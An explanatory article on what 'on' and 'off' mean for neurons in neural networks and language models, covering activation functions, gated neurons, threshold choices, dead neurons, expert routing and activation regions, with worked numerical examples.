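# Neuron "on" and "off" states: what they show about a model's decisions, and where they mislead

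## What does a neuron do inside a network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many small units of calculation, called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs one number. A large language model contains millions of neurons, so people who study these models use shorthand, usually borrowed from descriptions of the brain. A neuron is "on", or firing, if its output is above some threshold, and "off", or silent, otherwise. Explanations of a model's output are often lists of the neurons that were on.

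Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how far to trust such a list. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were the first thing the field studied in deep networks. Researchers later turned away from them, largely because many neurons fire on several seemingly unrelated things. In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are readable after all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at the AI developer Anthropic, argued the same in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Judging their case, or any other claim about what a firing neuron means, requires knowing what a neuron calculates and where the result goes.

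### From one neuron to an answer

A neuron multiplies each input by a corresponding number, called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. This total is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed rule, the activation function, turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, the number it passes on. The simplest widely used activation function is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

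*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and no bias. One neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its weighted sum is 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. A neighbouring neuron has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, which ReLU sets to zero because it is negative.

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. Only the activations change from one input to the next. Without the activation function, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

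Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The neurons that matter here are the hidden ones, between the input and the final output. (Usage wobbles in image models. There, as Feucht and Bau note, some researchers give the name "neuron" to a whole filter, which produces a map of values across the picture, and others to a single position in that map.)

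A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden neurons is enough to show how activations become a decision:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)
- score = 2·h1 + 0.1·h2 − 3·h3

The answer is "yes" if the score exceeds 1, and "no" otherwise. Here is the calculation for the input (2, 1.5), meaning x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.5.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Activation | Output weight | Contribution to the score |
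|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| h3 | −0.5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The score is 2.15, and the answer is "yes". A neuron's contribution is its activation times its output weight, so the activations alone do not determine the answer. The last two columns show how the decision is made.

### Neurons in a language model

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "so long and thanks for", for instance, "all" might get 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To write text, the model picks a token according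 to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of their textbook. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. The vector passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the token's residual stream.

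Every layer makes two such additions. The first comes from attention, the only part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, and may lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The second addition comes from the MLP block ("multilayer perceptron"; Jurafsky and Martin call it the feedforward layer), which contains the neurons and handles each token separately. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as one unit in the middle of an MLP block, with a single number as its activation. A neuron therefore has a separate activation at every token, and can be on at one word and off at the next.

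The MLP block has a simple formula in its classic form:

MLP(x) = ReLU(x·W1 + b1)·W2 + b2

Here x is the token's vector, after a step that rescales it to a standard range. The matrix W1 and the list b1 hold the neurons' weights and biases, so the expression inside the brackets lists all the pre-activations. ReLU turns them into activations. There are more neurons than entries in x, typically four times as many according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In the original transformer, the vector had 512 entries and the block had 2,048 neurons. W2 then converts the activations back into a vector the size of the residual stream.

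Each neuron has one row of W2 to itself. That row is a vector as long as the residual stream, and *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls it the neuron's output vector. Multiplying by W2 amounts to scaling every neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation and adding them all up. So for any one neuron:

addition to the residual stream = activation × output vector

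A neuron's output vector is the same for every text the model processes, and the input determines only how much of it is added. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed vector that steers the model by an amount that depends on context. Most recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is itself a product of two numbers, but the activation still multiplies a fixed output vector.

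This way of splitting up the block goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which likened each neuron to an entry in a memory. The input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector is the value stored under that key. This split follows from the formula, but the paper also conjectured that the value represents the tokens likely to follow the pattern. That is a claim about what training produces, so it needs evidence.

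The block's output is a weighted sum over all its neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes it as a weighted sum over "all activated neurons", which implicitly divides neurons into on and off. With ReLU the two descriptions agree, because an inactive neuron has activation zero and adds nothing to the sum. With an activation function that seldom returns exactly zero, researchers have to decide which neurons count as activated.

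### Logits, loss and perplexity

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, which the model multiplies entry by entry with the final residual stream. The sum of the products is the token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, keeping their order. A program can then take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the same neuron activations can be followed by different tokens.

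Each logit is a sum, apart from a final rescaling, because the residual stream is a sum. A neuron's direct share of the logit for "all" is its activation times the dot product of its output vector and the vector for "all". That dot product has the same role as the output weights 2, 0.1 and −3 in the small network. Unlike in the small network, a neuron in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, so its direct share can be a small part of its total effect. Attention also adds to the residual stream, and a list of neurons leaves out those additions.

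Researchers usually measure how well the whole model predicts by its loss. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "all", at 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If the next word is then "the", to which the model in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration gives 0.77, the loss is 0.26. The average loss for the two words is 0.54. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here about 1.72. The tutorial site Baeldung explains perplexity as a weighted branching factor, which here means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.72 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

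Studies that tamper with neurons often report the damage as a rise in average loss, which can hide large effects on individual tokens. If tampering cuts the probability of the right token from 0.44 to 0.04 at one place in a thousand-token text and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by only 0.0024, even though the model's answer at that place may have changed completely.

### Where "on" and "off" come from

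Physiologists in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found that a single nerve fibre responds fully or not at all, so a stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger impulse. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) built a mathematical theory on this "all-or-none" character in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Their idealised neuron fires if its inputs reach a threshold and otherwise stays silent. Its firing can therefore stand for a statement that is either true or false, and a network of such neurons can carry out logical operations.

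"On" or "off" fully describes a McCulloch–Pitts neuron, since it has no other property for the next unit to use. A ReLU neuron also has a threshold, but it can take a whole range of values above it, so h2 is on at both 0.01 and 150. Neural networks get their name from the 1943 model, and people still describe neurons as "firing", but Jurafsky and Martin (2020) wrote in an older draft that the modern use of these networks in language processing "no longer draws on these early biological inspirations".

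Neuroscience also supplied the method of recording from a single cell with an electrode while showing a subject pictures, to see which ones make the cell fire. In the best-known result, retold by Feucht and Bau, Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 that one cell in the hippocampus fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. Goh and colleagues later reported a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Feucht finds the parallel strained. CLIP has to connect pictures with names to do well in training, and Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt that line of work.

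The method carried over easily, because a computer can record every neuron at once. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan went beyond showing pictures. He had the computer adjust an image little by little until a chosen neuron fired as strongly as possible. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for early neurons contained lines and curves in particular positions, and the images for late neurons contained whole digits.

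### Three questions about one neuron

In McCulloch and Pitts's model, we can ask whether a neuron is on. Researchers who record from single cells ask what a neuron responds to. Neither answer is enough to determine what the neuron does to the output. In the small network, all three questions have exact answers, and the answers differ.

Whether a neuron is on depends on the input. On (2, 1.5), h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off, but on (3, 3) all three would be on.

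A neuron's input weights and bias determine which inputs make it fire. h1 fires when x1 is above 1, regardless of x2. h2 fires when x2 is positive, and h3 fires when x1 + x2 is above 4. Someone could find this out by feeding in numbers and watching the neurons, without looking at the score.

To know how a neuron affects the output, we also need the output weights. On the input (2, 1.5), h2 has the largest activation of the three neurons but almost no influence on the answer. Without its contribution of 0.15, the score would be 2, which is still a "yes". Without h1's contribution, the score would be only 0.15, and the answer would change to "no". A list of the neurons that are on doesn't show this difference between h1 and h2.

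Knowing which inputs a neuron responds to is not enough to know how it affects the network's answer. For example, h3 fires on large totals and pushes the answer strongly towards "no". If its output weight were changed from −3 to +3, it would fire on the same inputs, just as strongly, but push towards "yes".

In a real network, researchers have to measure separately what makes a neuron fire and how it affects the network's answers. Feucht and Bau describe a study of a network that sorts photographs by scene. The researchers first matched neurons to objects by checking which parts of a picture made them fire, and found one that fired at snow. To test whether the network's answers depended on that neuron, they switched it off, and accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10%.

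## When does a neuron count as "on"?

In a network built with ReLU, a neuron is on when its output is not zero, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used this definition in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, a study of Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, and called the distinction between on and off "trivial". Few current language models use ReLU, so for most of them researchers have to choose the threshold.

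### Smooth activation functions

Two common replacements for ReLU are GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) and SiLU (sigmoid linear unit, also known as Swish). For a pre-activation z:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and σ is the sigmoid function. Both rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as z grows. Multiplying z by either one therefore leaves a large positive z almost unchanged, shrinks a very negative z to almost zero, and partly shrinks values near zero.

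| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

For inputs below zero, SiLU and GELU output small negative values, no lower than about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU. Many researchers treat these values as zero, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a neuron in which they seem to matter.

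A larger pre-activation can also give a smaller activation. In the table, raising the pre-activation from −2 to −1 lowers GELU's output, because the function slopes downwards until z reaches about −0.752. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that about 60% of all neuron pre-activations in a conventional transformer were below that turning point in each of three training runs, so most of the time a larger pre-activation gave a smaller activation. Ranking inputs by pre-activation can therefore give a different order from ranking them by activation.

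### Gated neurons

Most current models also have a second weighted sum in each neuron. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several of these "gated" designs on a model that fills in missing stretches of text. To offset the extra weights, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per block in these designs from 3,072 to 2,048. At the end of training, the average loss on unseen text was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU, and 1.636 with a gated design called SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

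According to *Prox* (2026), gated designs have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU, and SwiGLU is the most widely used. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. According to *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 uses GEGLU, which replaces SwiGLU's SiLU with GELU.

A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of input weights, and it calculates its activation in four steps:

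1. Multiply the token's vector by the gate weights and add up the products. This is the gate's pre-activation.
2. Apply SiLU to get the gate value.
3. Multiply the same vector by the other list of weights and add up the products. This is the second input, and no activation function is applied to it.
4. Multiply the gate value by the second input.

The result is the neuron's activation, which scales its output vector as in any other neuron. People call the gate "open" if its pre-activation is positive and "closed" if it is negative, although a closed gate still lets a little through. Both sums can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations.

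| Gate pre-activation | Second input | Gate value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

In the second row, the gate is open and the second input is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector multiplied by about −5.3. If the output vector pushes towards a word, this activation pushes away from it as strongly as the first row's activation pushes towards it. In the last row, both sums are negative and their signs cancel, so the activation is about +0.8. You can't tell from the activation alone whether the gate was open, because an open gate at 2 with a second input of 0.46 would also give about 0.81.

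*Kolpona* (2026), which improves language models at writing chip designs, sets the weights of some SwiGLU neurons directly instead of training them. The gate weights determine where such a neuron is active, and the other input weights determine what it measures there. In one example, the sign of that measurement selects between two possible next tokens, so both signs are useful and neither is an "off" state. These neurons have no bias, so their gates would normally open at zero. To move the threshold, *Kolpona* uses a direction in which every token's vector has a value of about 1. For example, if three times that direction is subtracted from the gate weights, the gate opens only when the rest of its sum exceeds about 3.

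In trained neurons, the two sums often check for the same thing in two ways, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well", and it has a strong positive activation only if the gate and the second input both indicate that "well" is likely to come next. The largest activation they found was on "Oh", in a text that continued with "well". Requiring both sums to be positive narrows the range of inputs that make the neuron fire strongly.

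Some researchers split each neuron into two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates how many poles, rather than neurons, have a single main job. A pole still mixes two of the four sign combinations, because a positive activation can come from two positive sums or two negative ones.

The sign of a neuron's activation is a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's second-input weights and its output vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The two changes cancel out, but the activation changes sign on every token. Under a rule that calls positive activations "on", every "on" for that neuron would become "off" and vice versa.

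### What GLUScope displays

Older tools for browsing neurons list the texts on which each neuron has its largest activations. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a website that shows the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each combination occurred for each neuron. Each neuron's page has a table with a column for each combination, showing the highest, lowest and average values of the gate's pre-activation, the gate value, the second input and the final activation. Below the table are the texts with the most extreme values, 16 for each entry.

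The main example is neuron 9634 in the model's last layer. Its output vector is close to the vector for "again", so positive activations make "again" more likely and negative ones make it less likely.

| Gate | Second input | What GLUScope shows for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| open | negative | 67.7% of tokens; activations down to −5.12; the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
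| open | positive | activations up to 3.48; no clear pattern (the two strongest are on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes") |
| closed | negative | 17.34% of tokens; activations up to 1.58; "again" is often the next word or a plausible one, as after "once" |
| closed | positive | no clear pattern |

A tool that showed only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the cases involving "again", whose activations never exceed 1.58, even though these cases match the neuron's output vector most obviously. This is one neuron, and the website covers only a few selected ones, so the example doesn't show how often weak activations are the informative ones.

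The same neuron appears in Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper, where its activations are positive in contexts leading to "meanwhile" and "instead", as they would be under the opposite sign convention.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose someone runs a model on a large collection of text and finds that one neuron has an average activation of 0.3 and a maximum of 8. Its 97th percentile is 1.2, meaning 97% of its activations are below that, and its 3rd percentile is −0.9. They then run the model on the text "The old ship sank slowly". These numbers are invented, but researchers do use different rules to decide when a real neuron counts as on.

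| Rule for "on" | The (0.2) | old (0.6) | ship (1.6) | sank (5.0) | slowly (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | on | on | on | on | off |
| Above its own average (0.3) | off | on | on | on | off |
| Above its 97th percentile (1.2) | off | off | on | on | off |
| Above a quarter of its maximum (2) | off | off | off | on | off |
| Above its 97th or below its 3rd percentile | off | off | on | on | on |

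All five rules agree only on "sank".

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of methods for describing neurons, defines a neuron as having fired if its activation is above zero. The rule suits ReLU, but it can fail badly for gated neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the rule would label it "off" in exactly the cases where it adds "John". Changing the rule to "not zero" would catch those cases, but would also label nearly every neuron "on" at nearly every token.

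Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, so they set a threshold at each end. A percentile taken over a neuron's own activations fixes in advance how often the neuron counts as on. With these two thresholds, it would be on for 6% of tokens, whether it responds to a rare name or to every comma. The label then identifies which tokens are unusual for that neuron, but not which neurons fire more often than others.

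One rule counts a neuron as on when its activation exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. This lets some neurons be on more often than others, but it ties the threshold to the one token in the collection with the highest activation. Adding text can only raise that maximum, so a neuron that counted as on at "ship" may later count as off because someone found a stronger example elsewhere. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about, and is "somewhat against" standardising thresholds across neurons, since each neuron learns its own range. The choice of threshold affects what a neuron seems to be about. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and the steam engines of the period.

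Under one rule, a neuron is "on" when its activation is above **its own average**. This identifies where the neuron is more active than usual, even if its usual activation is high. A ReLU neuron that fires at every token would still be "off" at the tokens where its activation is below average.

Under other rules, whether a neuron counts as on also depends on the activations of other neurons. Tigges and colleagues also rank neurons against each other and test how well a model works with only the strongest activations in each pass. Under a ranking, an activation of 1.6 can count as on at one token and off at the next because other neurons fire more strongly at the second token.

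*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) defines a neuron as activated if removing it changes the model's resulting vector by more than a chosen amount, regardless of the size of its activation. If a similar rule were applied to the score in the small network described earlier, with a threshold of 1, h2 would count as "off" on the input (2, 1.5), even though it had the largest activation. Two studies that both count activated neurons may therefore be counting different things, if one defines "activated" by activation size and the other by effect.

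Researchers also have to decide whether to label a token or a whole text. The five activations in the ship example average 1.18, so the whole text falls just short of the 97th percentile, although "ship" and "sank" are both above it. Using the highest activation instead of the average would give 5. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), which looks for neurons that matter to particular tasks, removes the minus signs before averaging over a prompt. That would give 1.78 here, and the text would count as on at the same threshold. The paper describes its average as a practical compromise that saves memory and processing. However, a strong peak on one word can disappear in a long prompt, and the average doesn't distinguish pushing towards a word from pushing away from it.

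### Neurons that never fire, and neurons that always do

Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons fired in OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, court documents and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Voita and colleagues called these neurons "dead". All of them were in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more.

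A neuron that never fires over 20 million tokens might still fire on something very rare. Voita and colleagues allowed for this and thought it would fit their explanation, which is that early layers detect simple patterns such as individual words, and a large model has enough neurons for some to be specific to uncommon ones. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it rescales its vectors after each block instead of before, which suggests that a small design choice can change how many neurons ever fire.

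They also found neurons whose state depended on a token's position in the text and hardly on the words. Some were on at every position in a certain range and off outside it, whether the text was an encyclopedia article, a mathematics problem or code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons divided all the positions among them. When one of these neurons is on, we can infer where the token is but not what the text means.

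OPT dates from 2022, and its figures don't apply to models with other activation functions or training methods. Training can produce dead neurons deliberately or by accident. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalises activations during training so that more of them become zero, which reduces the computation needed to run the model. It counts a neuron as dead if its activation stays at zero throughout one training step, which covers just over a million tokens. At the penalty it recommends, more than 30% of neurons were dead by this measure. The OPT study used 20 million tokens, which gave each neuron more chances to activate.

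That definition needs exact zeros, which GELU and SiLU hardly ever produce. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) studied gated models trained with Muon, a popular algorithm for updating a model's weights. It counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the median for its layer and its share of the training updates was below 1% of the average. The 8.3-billion-parameter model Rnj-1 had about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, or roughly 1%, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead.

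Their explanation is that Muon can leave some neurons with small updates for so long that they never learn to contribute. In Rnj-1, over 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all four collections of text they tried, including code and mathematics, so these neurons probably weren't specialized for a particular subject. Dewulf and colleagues call the evidence from finished models preliminary, because a neuron with a stable function may also receive few updates. The 1% in Rnj-1 and the 70% in OPT can't be compared directly, since a "dead" neuron in Rnj-1 still outputs small numbers.

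In one model, *Kolpona* repurposes little-used neurons by writing its own weights over those with low average activations. It adds 128 new neurons per layer to a larger model, with all their weights set to zero. Until someone programs them, these neurons output zero for every input, so the model behaves exactly as before.

### Routers switch whole groups of neurons

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and the model skips the rest. Laguna-XS.2, for example, has 33.4 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them per token. A neuron in a skipped expert is truly off, even in a model with SwiGLU, because it has no activation for that token and adds nothing to the residual stream.

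The percentage of neurons that are "on" therefore depends on which neurons are counted in the total. Tigges and colleagues studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), their test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or about 7.8%. The model also has a shared expert that is always on. The test left its neurons untouched, so counting them raises the share kept to about 18%. Counting the skipped experts as well would lower the share again, because they add many neurons to the total and none to those kept.

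Routing also affects what a neuron appears to respond to. If the router sends an expert mostly legal text, its neurons have little else to fire on, even if they would respond to many other kinds of text. The inneratom-ai study found that neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the researchers replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. The researchers did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

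## How much of a decision does the on/off pattern fix?

A network's activation pattern on an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. In a ReLU network, the pattern fixes the formula that turns the input into a score. Two inputs with the same pattern have the same formula, but they can still get different scores and therefore different answers.

### One formula for each pattern

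Once we know which neurons are on, we can write out the whole calculation without ReLU, using the pre-activation for each neuron that is on and zero for each one that is off. In the small network from the first section, the input (2, 1.5) turns h1 and h2 on and leaves h3 off. That makes h1 equal to x1 − 1, h2 equal to x2 and h3 equal to 0:

score = 2·(x1 − 1) + 0.1·x2 − 3·0 = 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 2

For (2, 1.5), the formula gives a score of 2.15, so the answer is still "yes". The input (1.2, 1) has the same on/off pattern and uses the same formula, but its score is 0.5, so the answer is "no".

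Three neurons could form eight patterns, but this network can produce only seven. The missing one has h3 on and the others off, which would require x1 to be at most 1, x2 at most 0, and their sum above 4.

| h1, h2, h3 | Score | An input that gets "yes" | An input that gets "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 0 | none | (0, −1) |
| on, off, off | 2·x1 − 2 | (2, −1) | (1.2, −1) |
| off, on, off | 0.1·x2 | (−10, 12) | (0, 1) |
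| on, on, off | 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 2 | (2, 1.5) | (1.2, 1) |
| on, off, on | 10 − x1 − 3·x2 | (5, −0.5) | (13, −1) |
| off, on, on | 12 − 3·x1 − 2.9·x2 | (−10, 14.1) | (0, 5) |
| on, on, on | 10 − x1 − 2.9·x2 | (2.5, 1.6) | (3, 3) |

The on/off pattern determines the answer by itself only when every neuron is off. Otherwise, it determines how much each input raises or lowers the score. With h1 and h2 on, raising x1 by 1 raises the score by 2. With all three on, it lowers the score by 1, because x1's effect through h3, towards "no", is larger than its effect through h1, towards "yes". When h3 turns on, the score starts changing at a different rate, but it doesn't jump, because h3's activation starts from zero. Mathematicians call a function like this piecewise linear.

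The same reasoning works for any number of layers. *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) proves that, for a given on/off pattern, the pre-activation of any neuron in a ReLU network is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. The paper computes these weights for a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. On an average image, only 17% of the network's neurons were on.

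The weights linking one neuron to the pixels often differed from image to image, because they depend on which earlier neurons are on. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that a neuron doesn't necessarily detect one particular pattern. They also found that small changes to an image often changed the activation pattern but not the predicted digit. Two inputs can also share an activation pattern and get different answers, as in the small network.

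### How many patterns occur

All the inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form an activation region. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space of inputs in two along a flat boundary, which is a straight line if each input consists of two numbers. These boundaries cut the space into flat-sided shapes, or polytopes. Neurons in later layers cut the shapes further, along boundaries that can bend where they meet earlier ones.

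A network with N neurons can have at most 2^N patterns, since each neuron has two states. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the number of patterns a network can reach grows exponentially with its depth. They explain this by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. For instance, a layer that computes absolute value gives the same result for −3 and 3. Any boundary that a later layer draws at 3 therefore also appears at −3, and each further fold multiplies the number of copies.

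Networks rarely come near this limit in practice. One design produces a zigzag with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons, but *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the zigzag's structure. The paper also reports that in ordinary networks trained on MNIST, the number of regions along straight lines through the space of images stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training.

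A companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proves an upper bound on the average number of regions under certain conditions on the weights and biases. The bound depends on the number of neurons and inputs, but not on depth. In a flat, two-dimensional slice through the inputs, the number of regions should be about half the square of the number of neurons. For three layers of 20 neurons that is 1,800, out of 2^60 (more than a billion billion) possible on/off patterns. During training on MNIST, the measured counts changed little from this starting value. The paper's explanation is that many regions can form only if neurons switch on and off many times as the input changes, and training seldom produces weights that cause this.

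These counts are small because they cover only slices of the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a single layer of 60 neurons, each with random weights on all 784, can produce all 2^60 on/off patterns. A network can therefore have far more regions than there are images in any collection. The boundaries also get closer to the inputs as networks grow. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, so with ten times as many neurons the distance is roughly ten times smaller.

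A new pattern doesn't always mean a new formula. If h2's output weight in the small network were 0, turning h2 on would change the pattern but not the score's formula. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which are stretches of input space with a single formula. A network always has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and for typical weights the two numbers are very similar.

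### Regions as units of meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using regions instead of single neurons as the basic units for explaining a network. It mainly criticized another popular unit, the direction, which is a particular combination of activations. If directions are the basic units, the direction carries the meaning and its length carries the intensity, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number should not change the meaning.

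When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations in a hidden layer of an image classifier, its output for an image of a cougar changed to "cheetah". Scaling can push neurons in later layers across their thresholds, which changes the formula. The same happens in the small network, where doubling (2, 1.5) to (4, 3) turns on h3 and the score drops from 2.15 to −2.7.

How much of a decision the on/off pattern fixes depends on the network's biases. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Deep Gated Networks*, point out that a ReLU network without biases has the same pattern on an input x and on 2x. Its output for 2x is therefore twice its output for x, so training cannot make the network label one +1 and the other −1.

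On the polytope view, a direction has a stable meaning inside one region but may mean something else in another. Neighbouring regions should have similar meanings, because most of their neurons are in the same state. Black and colleagues tested two predictions of this view on image classifiers and language models. They report that a region can correspond to a single meaning where a direction mixes several, and that the density of boundaries between regions reflects differences in meaning.

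In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, one commenter on the AI safety research site objected that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its inputs into polytopes. The division follows from the mathematics of ReLU, so it isn't evidence that the regions mean anything. Answering questions there, Sharkey said that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes, and that the two are essentially the same if all the boundaries pass through the origin. The paper acknowledges that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions and are worth using only if they predict more. Whether they do depends on what training does to the on/off patterns, which researchers have tested more directly by separating those patterns from the rest of the network.

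### Splitting the output into paths

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each ReLU neuron as a gate that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). (A SwiGLU neuron's gate can take many values.) They follow every path that runs from an input to the output through one neuron in each layer. Each path contributes its input multiplied by all the gates and weights along it, so a path with any gate at 0 contributes nothing.

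Their formula assumes a network without biases, but we can include a bias by treating it as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. For (2, 1.5), the small network then has these paths:

| Path | Input × gate | Product of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → score | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| constant → h1 → score | 1 × 1 = 1 | −2 | −2 |
| x2 → h2 → score | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
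| x1 → h3 → score | 2 × 0 = 0 | −3 | 0 |
| x2 → h3 → score | 1.5 × 0 = 0 | −3 | 0 |
| constant → h3 → score | 1 × 0 = 0 | 12 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.15. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the second column the neural path feature and the third the neural path value. The output is their inner product, which is the sum of the row-by-row products. The path value changes only if training changes the weights, so only the path feature changes from one input to the next.

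A larger network has too many paths to list. The network that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on MNIST has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 neurons, which makes about 210 billion paths. If half the neurons in each hidden layer are on, one path in sixteen is active.

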